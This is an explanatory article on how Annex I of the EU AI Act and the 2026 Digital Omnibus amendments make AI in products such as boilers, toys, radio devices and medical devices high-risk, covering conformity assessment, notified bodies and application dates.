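# Annex I of the EU AI Act: how product safety law makes an AI system high-risk

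## What Annex I lists and when its rules apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Most of them fall on the provider, the person or company that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Annex I lists 20 other EU laws on the safety of products, from toys and lifts to cars and drones. An AI system becomes high-risk through this list when it is either one of those products or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

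*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It rewrote the definition of a safety component, moved machinery from one section of Annex I to the other, and postponed the high-risk rules.

### How EU product law works

A single EU law sets the safety rules for gas appliances, and a manufacturer whose boiler meets them may sell it in all 27 member states without a separate permit from each. Lawyers call such laws Union harmonisation legislation. Many of them follow a common template, the New Legislative Framework, which the EU adopted in 2008 so that laws on different products would share the same definitions and procedures.

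The template begins with essential requirements, which set the result a product must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, a boiler must not release gas dangerously, but the manufacturer chooses the valve.

Harmonised standards make it easier to prove compliance with a requirement that broad. The European standards organisations write these detailed technical specifications at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it does not. Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can prove compliance some other way, but this usually costs more and leaves more room for argument. Where suitable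 standards are missing, the Commission can sometimes adopt common specifications, which have much the same effect.

Conformity assessment is the procedure in which the manufacturer shows, before sale, that the product complies. Each product law sets out which procedures manufacturers may use for which products, and more dangerous products generally get stricter ones. The least strict is internal production control, in which the manufacturer does all the checking. Stricter procedures involve a notified body. This is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has designated and "notified" to the Commission. It may examine a specimen of the product, audit the manufacturer's quality system or inspect units one by one.

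The annexes to the Machinery Regulation, as listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, cover the whole template. Annex III of that regulation contains the essential requirements, Annex IV the technical documentation and Annex V the declaration of conformity. Annexes VI to X set out the assessment procedures, from internal production control to the verification of single units.

Finally, the manufacturer signs the EU declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the EU laws that provide for the marking, though shoppers often mistake it for an authority's seal of approval. National market surveillance authorities check products afterwards and can order unsafe ones off the market.

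The AI Act copies this design. Its high-risk requirements, Articles 8 to 15, serve as its essential requirements and cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act's definitions of "conformity assessment" and "CE marking" both refer to those requirements (the full definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A boiler containing a high-risk AI system therefore falls under two laws with nearly the same structure, so one procedure can cover both.

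The European Union adds AI requirements to products that already have a safety law because of risks specific to AI. Recital 37 of its amending regulation names bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, openness to attack and lack of transparency. For example, a rule about gas valves does little to stop a flame-monitoring model from failing on a burner type missing from its training data.

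### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Article 6(2), although no product safety law covers it.

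Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets both of two conditions. First, the system is itself a product covered by one of the Annex I laws, or is "intended to be used as a safety component" of such a product. Second, the product is "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment" under that law. A safety component is a part that protects health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them.

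A system can meet the tests of both routes. If it does, and the product law is in Section A of Annex I, the amended Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in that law.

### The list

Annex I has two sections. The entries below follow the amended wording in *Annex I*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act.

| Point | Products or field | Law |
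|---|---|---|
| **Section A** | | |
| 2 | Toys | Directive 2009/48/EC |
| 3 | Recreational craft and personal watercraft | Directive 2013/53/EU |
| 4 | Lifts and safety components for lifts | Directive 2014/33/EU |
| 5 | Equipment and protective systems for potentially explosive atmospheres | Directive 2014/34/EU |
| 6 | Radio equipment | Directive 2014/53/EU |
| 7 | Pressure equipment | Directive 2014/68/EU |
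| 8 | Cableway installations | Regulation (EU) 2016/424 |
| 9 | Personal protective equipment | Regulation (EU) 2016/425 |
| 10 | Appliances burning gaseous fuels | Regulation (EU) 2016/426 |
| 11 | Medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 |
| 12 | In vitro diagnostic medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/746 |
| **Section B** | | |
| 13 | Civil aviation security | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 |
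| 14 | Two- or three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 |
| 15 | Agricultural and forestry vehicles | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 |
| 16 | Marine equipment | Directive 2014/90/EU |
| 17 | Interoperability of the rail system | Directive (EU) 2016/797 |
| 18 | Motor vehicles and trailers: approval and market surveillance | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 |
| 19 | Motor vehicles and trailers: general safety, protection of occupants and vulnerable road users | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 |
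| 20 | Civil aviation, only for unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 |
| 21 | Machinery | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 |

The numbering starts at 2 because the Digital Omnibus on AI deleted point 1, the old Machinery Directive, and added the newer Machinery Regulation as point 21. Guides from before July 2026 still show machinery in Section A.

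Point 20 lists the aviation law, but only for the design, production and placing on the market of drones and the equipment for flying them remotely. So an AI system in the cockpit of a crewed airliner does not become high-risk through this entry.

The official heading of Section A is "Union harmonisation legislation based on the New Legislative Framework", while Section B holds "other" harmonisation legislation. That was a fair description in 2024. Section B includes the legislation on cars, for example, which need approval from a public authority before sale, under a system older than the framework and quite different from it. Since July 2026 the headings have been slightly misleading, because the Machinery Regulation has all the parts of the framework but was put in Section B as a political choice about how to regulate AI in machines.

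### What the split changes

For a high-risk system in a Section A product, the AI Act applies together with the product law. The provider must meet Articles 8 to 15, run a quality management system under Article 17 and put the AI through the product's conformity assessment, or risk a fine under Article 99. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (binding rules that Parliament or the Council can block) under the new Article 2(13). These will specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act duty, and how far that duty can be reduced.

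For Section B, Article 2(2) removes nearly all of this. Under it, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) is the classification rule. Article 60a allows member states to permit tests of such systems in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, most of them the sector laws of Section B. Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 covers later reviews of the Act. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (test environments that an authority supervises), also apply, but only to the extent that the sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Article 2(2) leaves out the requirements themselves, the provider's duties, the conformity assessment rules and the fines.

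An AI system that monitors the flame in a gas boiler and cuts off the fuel when combustion becomes dangerous is high-risk if it meets the conditions of Article 6(1). So is one that detects pedestrians in front of a car and triggers the brakes. The boiler is a Section A product, so Articles 8 to 15 apply directly to the provider of the flame monitor. The provider of the pedestrian detector has no such duties under the AI Act. Any AI requirements it faces must come from vehicle law, and they apply only once the Commission writes them into the detailed rules made under that law.

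The high-risk label has a use even where the AI Act attaches almost no duties to it. In machinery law, for instance, the Commission must now write AI requirements for exactly those systems that Article 6(1) makes high-risk. Recital 27, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amending regulation, describes Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act and says the sector laws are expected to add corresponding requirements "in due course". The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2028 for machinery, but none for the other eight entries.

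The new Annex XIV reflects the same division. Its codes define which AI systems a notified body may assess under the AI Act. Each of points 2 to 12 of Annex I has one code, but points 13 to 21 have none because notified bodies under the AI Act do not assess Section B products.

### The dates

None of the high-risk rules for Annex I systems apply yet. In the 2024 text, they were to start on 2 August 2027, a year after those for Annex III. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, would have replaced the fixed dates. The rules would have started some months after the Commission decided that standards and other support for compliance were available, with a final date in case that decision never came. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

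| | Annex I systems | Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 text | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, and 2 August 2028 at the latest | 6 months after the decision, and 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| Amended Article 113, now in force | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

So the legislators kept the Commission's backstop dates and dropped the decision that could have made the rules apply earlier. This gave companies a fixed date to plan around and the longest delay the proposal allowed. Under the proposal, a decision before August 2027 would have brought the start for Annex I systems forward.

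The amendment entered into force six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply, and recital 46 cites that approaching date as the reason for urgency.

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act start to apply on 2 August 2028. They contain the classification rules, the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) and others in the supply chain. In recitals 2 and 40, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have replaced them, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. The legislators argued that keeping the original dates would have raised costs by more than could be justified.

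Both delays matter a good deal because the Act follows the template of product law. Without harmonised standards, providers get no presumption of conformity, and each must work out alone what "accuracy" or "human oversight" requires of a product such as a boiler. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI keeps that option only if standards or common specifications also cover all of the AI requirements, so if standards are missing, it may need outside assessment. Without national authorities to designate them, there are too few notified bodies to carry out these assessments.

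Raposo had earlier criticised the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes of 2026 "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. This is close to true for most Section A products. Articles 8 to 15 are almost unchanged, and a medical device maker will face roughly the same requirements in 2028 as it would have in 2027, minus any that delegated acts under Article 2(13) remove. The criticism fits machinery poorly, because the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machine builders. The narrower definition of a safety component may also permanently remove some systems from the high-risk class.

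The delay does not guarantee that the supporting measures will be ready. Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have them ready in due time, but the start date no longer depends on this. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply on 2 August 2028 without them, unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

### Products already on sale

Under Article 111(2), an AI system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Recital 39 explains that the date a system reaches the market is the day the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service in the EU, and that later units of the same model are treated like the first.

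Suppose a manufacturer sells the first boiler with its AI flame monitor on 10 July 2028, about three weeks before the AI Act's high-risk requirements begin to apply, and keeps selling the same model into 2030. None of those boilers needs to meet the requirements, though the gas appliance law still applies to all of them. In autumn 2030, the manufacturer redesigns the flame monitor around a new AI model and different sensors. If the change is significant, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, including conformity assessment, before selling the new version. If the first boiler had gone on sale in September 2028, the requirements would have applied from the first unit.

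Article 111(2) does not define "significant changes", so it is hard to tell which changes count. Recital 177 of the 2024 text treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. That definition is hard to apply here, because a system from before August 2028 never had to go through an assessment against those requirements. A change of intended purpose would presumably count and a security patch presumably would not, but retraining the model on new data is a less clear case.

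Companies benefit from the rule if they launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, which is easier with a boiler than with software updated every month. The 2024 text was less generous because it set the cut-off for every high-risk system at 2 August 2026, a year before the Annex I rules were due to start. The amended article uses the start date as the cut-off.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If a manufacturer launched protective suits with a built-in AI alarm for public fire services in July 2028, that launch date would exempt it only until then.

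## Household products: deciding whether the AI is high-risk

A company that launches a new boiler, toy or thermostat after 2 August 2028 must first work out whether the AI in it meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The AI must be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and product law must require third-party assessment. Gas boilers meet the second condition, but radio devices almost never do. Whether toys meet it depends on what "required" means.

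The fullest guidance on both conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission wrote the draft before the Digital Omnibus became law, so it uses the 2024 definition of a safety component and does not cover the new Article 6(1a) to (1c). The consultation closed on 23 July, and as of early December the guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article from a privacy software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a starting point, and a company that classifies its product differently should expect to explain why.

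### Safety functions and dangerous failures

The AI in household goods is nearly always a component. The Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right when a company sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and an Annex I law regulates it directly. Few household AI systems meet these conditions. For instance, a chatbot app for children is not a toy, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 on the safety of toys* (2025) excludes interactive software for leisure and entertainment.

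A robot toy built entirely around its AI is a harder case. If the robot counts as an AI system that is itself a toy, it meets the first condition even if the AI is harmless. The Commission does not seem to take this view. In its example of an AI system that recommends music in a connected toy, the Commission asks whether the system is a safety component, which it is not.

Most cases therefore depend on the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) of the AI Act. A component qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. This definition applies to every Annex I law, so a part can be a safety component under the AI Act even if the gas or toy law defines the term differently.

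Whether a component has a safety function depends on what the provider intends it to do. The Digital Omnibus made this explicit by adding a clause that the intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The evidence of that purpose is in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. A flame monitor that cuts off the fuel clearly qualifies. So does software that warns when a safety-related part is wearing out, or that stops a boiler from starting when it detects abnormal behaviour. The Commission's draft already used almost the same test, so that part of the draft should still apply after the amendment.

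Under the other half of the definition, an AI system is a safety component if its failure could be dangerous, whatever the provider intended it to do. In paragraph 43 of the draft, the Commission describes an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the optimiser is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, as long as the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

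This stops a manufacturer from avoiding the rules by calling a safety-critical system an efficiency feature. It also gives engineers some control over the classification. If a separate, conventional device shuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes dangerous, the manufacturer can argue that a faulty optimiser would waste fuel without endangering anyone. That argument would not work for the flame monitor, because its intended purpose makes it a safety component even if the boiler has a backup.

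The Commission counts wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, as well as complete breakdowns. The danger from a failure has to be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience alone is not enough. The way the AI reaches the product does not matter, so a combustion optimiser can be high-risk whether it is installed in the factory, added by a software update or run as a remote service.

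Toys show how far the second half of the definition might reach. An AI system that brakes an electric ride-on car before it hits a wall clearly has a safety function, but the chatbot in a talking doll does not, since its purpose is play. However, the Commission counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. The European Parliament and Council also want toy makers to consider risks to mental health when they assess digitally connected toys. The doll's chatbot could therefore be a safety component if it can be expected to give a child dangerous or seriously disturbing answers. The draft has no example of this kind, which is probably the one toy companies most need.

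### What the 2026 exclusion changes

Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its only use is for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) removes most of this seemingly broad exemption for household AI, because a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

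To see whether the exclusion does anything, one can classify the same boiler systems with and without it.

| AI system in a gas boiler | Result of a failure | Article 3(14) alone | With Article 6(1a) and (1b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame monitor that cuts off the fuel | Explosion or fire | Safety component | Safety component |
| Combustion optimiser with no independent cut-off | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Safety component | Safety component |
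| Heating scheduler | Discomfort or higher bills | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |
| Scheduler that controls the heating only while the owners are away | Frozen pipes and a flooded house | Safety component | Probably not a safety component |

Only the last system, the scheduler, changes classification, because its failure damages property but hurts nobody. Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) covers only "health and safety". So Article 6(1a) removes the scheduler from the high-risk class, and on a literal reading no provision puts it back.

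A provider should be careful about relying on this argument. An authority could answer that protecting a house from frost is a safety-related aspect of heating, in which case Article 6(1a) never applied. It could also cite recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus, where the legislators describe a safety component as covering harm to persons or property. They kept property in Article 3(14) when they amended that definition. The recital gives no reason for leaving property out of Article 6(1b), and the omission may be a drafting slip.

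The exclusion changes the outcome only in cases of damage to property. A system used solely for convenience or optimisation has no safety function, and Article 6(1b) covers every such system whose failure would endanger people. Providers mainly gain clarity, because an appliance maker can now cite a binding article instead of arguing from the general definition.

Article 6(1b) and the Commission's draft may also differ slightly on how likely the danger has to be. The article applies where failure "would" endanger health and safety, while the draft often uses "could". The Commission will have to choose between the two in the final version, and the choice matters for products such as smart thermostats, where the danger depends on who lives in the house. The Commission generally regards AI that learns a household's routine as harmless, but makes an exception for thermostats, door locks and child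 locks whose failure could endanger children or vulnerable people.

### When a toy is "required" to have outside assessment

The boiler meets the second condition because the gas appliance law, Regulation (EU) 2016/426, always requires the manufacturer to use a notified body. The boiler's AI is therefore high-risk if it is a safety component.

Under Article 26 of the new toy regulation, a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the relevant safety requirements "shall use the internal production control procedure", which is self-assessment. A notified body must examine the toy if such standards do not exist, if the manufacturer has applied them only in part or not at all, or if the Commission cited a standard with a restriction that affects the toy. The same applies if the manufacturer considers that the toy's nature or design makes outside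 examination necessary.

Suppose a company builds the ride-on car with AI braking and follows every relevant toy standard, so no outside body has to examine the car. Read literally, Article 6(1) suggests that the car is not a product "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". Many businesses have assumed this about products they can assess themselves, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

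In section 2.3 of the draft, the Commission reaches the opposite conclusion. It reasons that the condition is meant to pick out products that the law treats as complex or risky enough to need more than the manufacturer's own assurance. Some laws let manufacturers assess such products themselves, but only if they apply standards covering all the relevant requirements. The Commission regards this as another way of achieving the same control, so products assessed this way still face the "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale that it considers decisive. The manufacturer's choice of procedure therefore does not determine whether the AI is high-risk.

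The Commission applies this to toys under both routes in Article 26. Since every toy must take one route or the other, the second condition never excludes a toy. Osborne Clarke concludes that substantially more AI systems may be high-risk than a plain reading of the Act suggests, and that most of the analysis will now be about the first condition.

A good argument supports the Commission's result. On the literal reading, two identical ride-on cars could end up in different classes because one manufacturer followed the toy standards and the other proved safety some other way. The standards that got the first car out of the high-risk class might have nothing to do with its AI. The toy regulation contains no specific safety requirements for AI hazards and leaves these to the AI Act, so a company could avoid the AI requirements by following standards on sharp edges and flammability.

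The Commission's reasoning is weaker than its conclusion. The phrase "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" does not appear in Article 6(1), and a manufacturer that checks its own toy against a standard has not had a third party assess it. The Commission relies on recital 15 of the toy regulation, where the legislators wrote that opting out of third-party assessment "should not affect the classification" of the AI. The recital is strong evidence of what they wanted for toys, but it is not binding, and it begins by describing toys that "require" third-party assessment, when the meaning of "require" is itself in dispute.

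The argument may not matter for some toys. A manufacturer can assess its own toy only if standards cover all the safety requirements it identified in its safety assessment. If the AI brake creates a hazard that the general safety requirement covers but no standard does, the toy law itself requires a notified body, so the car is high-risk on either reading.

### What the Digital Omnibus settles about self-assessment

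A product that contains high-risk AI does not necessarily have to go to a notified body. Under recital 20 and the amended Article 43(3), if the product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards, that option remains, and the manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system".

Article 43(3) supports the Commission's position, although it does not define which products are high-risk. If the option to self-assess always took a product out of the high-risk class, no self-assessed product would have high-risk AI, and Article 43(3) would have nothing to apply to. The most natural reading of Articles 6(1) and 43(3) together is that a product is "required" to undergo third-party assessment if its law demands this from any manufacturer that does not follow the standards. This reading covers toys without relying on the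 idea of enhanced scrutiny.

Still, the wording is awkward, because Article 43(3) refers to high-risk products for which the product law does not require a notified body, while under Article 6(1) a product can be high-risk only if that law requires third-party assessment. "Required" must mean something different in each article, and the Digital Omnibus does not define it in either.

A second problem is the condition that standards or common specifications must also cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. If none do, the ride-on car needs a notified body because of its AI, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that AI alone does not make one necessary. The best reading is probably that the high-risk label does not remove the option of doing without a notified body, but a lack of standards does. This distinction makes little difference to a toy maker without standards, who still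 needs a notified body.

Nobody could use the self-assessment option today. The Commission asked the European standardisation organisations for the AI standards in May 2023, and they missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. That standard relates to Article 17, but self-assessment requires standards covering Articles 8 to 15.

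The toy entry in Annex I is also out of date. It still refers to Directive 2009/48/EC, because the Digital Omnibus changed the list only for machinery. The new toy regulation repeals the directive on 1 August 2030, and under its Article 56, references to the directive will then count as references to the regulation, so the AI Act will not need another amendment. For the two years before that, toy makers will apply the high-risk rules together with the old directive, which offers much the same choice between self-assessment and a notified body. The Commission's argument from recital 15 applies somewhat less directly to those years, because the recital belongs to a law whose assessment procedures will not yet apply.

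### Radio devices

Any product with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is likely to come under the Radio Equipment Directive, so this entry in Annex I could cover a large share of modern household goods. The Commission expects the first condition to exclude most of them. It gives the example of a thermostat that learns when people are at home and adjusts the temperature, and it takes a similar view of most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions.

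But if the thermostat also detects when an electric heater is overheating and cuts the power, that is a safety function, so the AI meets the first condition. The directive lets the manufacturer assess electrical safety itself, even without applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer needs a notified body only for certain other requirements, such as efficient use of the radio spectrum, and only if it has not fully followed the standards for them. A company with an unusual antenna design might therefore need a notified body for the radio but not for the heater cut-off.

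Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition if it needs third-party assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". The main examples are spectrum and electromagnetic interference. The thermostat's assessment is of this kind, so the thermostat is not high-risk, even though its AI has a safety function.

This matters more because the Commission's test is broad. Under the spectrum rules, a radio manufacturer, like a toy maker, can either follow the standards or go to a notified body. If that choice alone counted as enhanced scrutiny, almost any Wi-Fi device with an AI safety component could be high-risk. The Commission left spectrum out when discussing what a safety component protects, but section 2.3 counts scrutiny that serves public interests in general, including the environment. The final guidelines will have to narrow this test, because under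 Article 6(1c) an assessment now counts only if it is required at least partly for health or safety.

Privacy and fraud are presumably excluded too, since the words "in particular" in the article imply that spectrum and interference are not a complete list. A toy that films or talks to children over the internet may also need outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of connected products, but that does not meet the second condition either, because that law is not in Annex I.

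Adding a radio to a product does not exempt it. A boiler with a Wi-Fi module falls under both the radio law and the gas law, and the gas law requires a notified body for safety reasons. Because of the word "solely" in Article 6(1c), the boiler therefore stays high-risk if its AI is a safety component.

Article 6(1c) leaves one difficult case open, because it describes the excluded spectrum and interference risks as those "that do not affect health and safety". For example, a pendant might use AI to detect when an older person falls and then call for help by radio. If interference blocks the call, the person may lie injured for hours. A manufacturer that has not followed the radio standards needs a notified body because of a spectrum problem, but this problem plainly affects health, so Article 6(1c) may not exempt the pendant. Under the Commission's broad test, the pendant might be high-risk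 even if the manufacturer followed the standards.

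## Medical devices: checking the AI within an existing assessment

Software that reads chest X-rays and marks shadows that could be lung cancer falls under point 11 of Annex I, the Medical Devices Regulation. It has a medical purpose, so it is a medical device even if the company sells no hardware with it. It meets the first condition of Article 6(1) because the AI is itself the product. It would meet that condition even if it were not a safety component, so the new exclusion for convenience and optimisation features does not change the result. Whether it meets the second condition depends on its risk class under device law.

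### From risk class to high-risk AI

Device law has four risk classes, from I (lowest) to III (highest). Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. The company and its notified body may disagree about which class applies to software that could miss a tumour, given that a radiologist also looks at the image. The class affects how closely the notified body examines the software, but the AI is high-risk either way, because every class above I requires a notified body. Following harmonised standards can exempt a toy manufacturer from this requirement, but not the manufacturer of a device in these classes.

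*MDCG 2025-6* (2025) includes a table that links each class to the AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives, issued this non-binding guidance jointly with the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus, but the amendment did not change these links. The table's last column assumes that the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it.

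| Device | Notified body? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, ordinary | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| In vitro diagnostics, class A, not sterile | No | No |
| In vitro diagnostics, class A sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

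The device class determines whether the AI is high-risk, but classifying the AI as high-risk does not raise the device's class.

A powered wheelchair is normally in class I, so its manufacturer can check it, sign the declaration of conformity and sell it without outside assessment. If an AI system in the wheelchair brakes before a staircase, that system is a safety component, but it is not high-risk. On the Commission's reading, the same system in a child's ride-on car would be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), the classification depends on whether the relevant product law requires outside assessment, and the legislators who wrote those laws mostly did not have AI in mind.

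A class I device sold sterile needs a notified body's assessment, but only for the aspects related to sterility. According to the guidance, this is enough to meet the AI Act's third-party assessment condition, so an AI safety component in the device would be high-risk for a reason unrelated to the AI. Article 6(1c) does not help the manufacturer, because infection is a risk to health.

A hospital that trains its own X-ray reader and uses it only in-house needs no notified body if it meets the conditions of the health institution exception in Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation. Its AI is therefore not high-risk, even if it works exactly like a commercial product that is. The Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges the possible risks and promises further guidance on such devices.

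### One assessment for two laws

Under the amended Article 43(3), the X-ray company follows the assessment procedure in medical device law instead of going through a separate AI assessment. For most diagnostic software, that procedure combines an audit of the company's quality management system with a review of technical documentation.

As part of that procedure, the notified body checks whether the system meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It might ask whether the training images include enough older patients and enough pictures from portable machines, whether the software keeps usable logs, and whether a radiologist can easily overrule it. It also assesses the quality management system required by Article 17, meaning the company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the AI.

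Finally, Article 43(3) brings in parts of Annex VII, which contains the AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment.

| Part of Annex VII | Effect on the X-ray company |
|---|---|
| Point 3 | It applies for approval of its quality management system and reports later changes. |
| Point 4.3 | The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. |
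| Point 4.4 | The notified body can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own if the company's tests do not satisfy it. |
| Point 4.5 | As a last resort, the notified body gets access to the trained model and its parameters. |
| Point 4.6, fifth paragraph | If the training data fail the requirements, the company must retrain the model before it applies again. |
| Point 5 | The notified body audits the quality management system periodically after approval. |

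The 2024 text did not mention the Article 17 assessment or points 3 and 5. The Digital Omnibus therefore gives notified bodies more to check here, although the legislators presented it as a simplification. Article 43(3) still leaves out the paragraphs of point 4.6 on a separate AI certificate, so the company should need only the certificate under device law.

Third-party assessment can be less thorough than it sounds, because a notified body does not necessarily read every product's file before sale. In class IIa, it must examine at least one representative device in each category, and in class IIb at least one in each generic device group. The Medical Device Coordination Group thinks these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. If the company also makes a program that detects hand fractures, and the notified body samples that one, the chest software could go on sale before anyone outside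 the company has studied its training data. This seems to conflict with point 4.3, which has no exception for sampling, but the group is probably right, since Article 43(3) makes the device procedure the main one.

The company also combines the paperwork for the two laws. Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single set of technical documentation, so the company adds the AI material to its device file. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the AI part, which notified bodies must accept. Under Article 47(3), the company then signs one EU declaration of conformity and puts one CE marking on the product.

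Retraining the model later can trigger a new assessment, because Article 43(4) requires one after any substantial modification. The company can often avoid this by describing planned changes in the original documentation. If the notified body assesses those changes at the start, they do not count as substantial modifications. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, they should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either. A plan to retrain every year on images from new hospitals, within fixed accuracy limits, might qualify, but an unplanned new function that detects heart failure would not.

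The guidance's answer on devices already on sale is out of date. The group looked at when each individual unit reached the market, rather than when the first unit of the model did.

### Who may check the AI

A notified body that is good at judging clinical evidence may know little about machine learning. Article 43(3) of the AI Act therefore lets bodies designated under device law assess the AI requirements only if the authorities verified, when designating them, that they meet Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11). Paragraphs 4 and 5 concern the bodies' independence from the companies they assess. Paragraphs 10 and 11 concern competence, including permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data.

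These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start. The Digital Omnibus has no rule for a body that has applied but is still waiting for a decision in August 2028. According to the introduction to Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out assessments. But Article 43(3) gives existing notified bodies their power directly, and that power would be of little use if it lapsed whenever an authority was slow to decide, so a body that is still waiting can probably carry out assessments.

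Article 28(8) is supposed to make designation quicker. A body can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both laws, and a body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act. Under Article 28(9), the authority that handles designations under the product law also handles the single application, unless the member state chooses another. These arrangements apply only where the product law provides for them. The Medical Devices Regulation is seven years older than the AI Act, and its designation procedure does not appear to do so yet. In the meantime, Article 29(4) allows a body to reuse documents and certificates from its existing designation.

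The Annex XIV codes that limit what a notified body may assess cover types of technology as well as product laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation. The X-ray reader would need a notified body with the codes for medical devices and for machine learning systems that process images and video. If the software also drafted the radiologist's report with a generative model, the body would presumably need the code for generative AI too. A company's current notified body may therefore be unable to assess its next product.

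Notified bodies may also lack the capacity for AI assessments. A shortage of these bodies was an early concern under the current device laws, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, and legislators extended the transition from the older rules until 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class. Notified bodies will have to prepare for AI assessments while still certifying the last of those older devices.

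### How far companies can avoid doing the work twice

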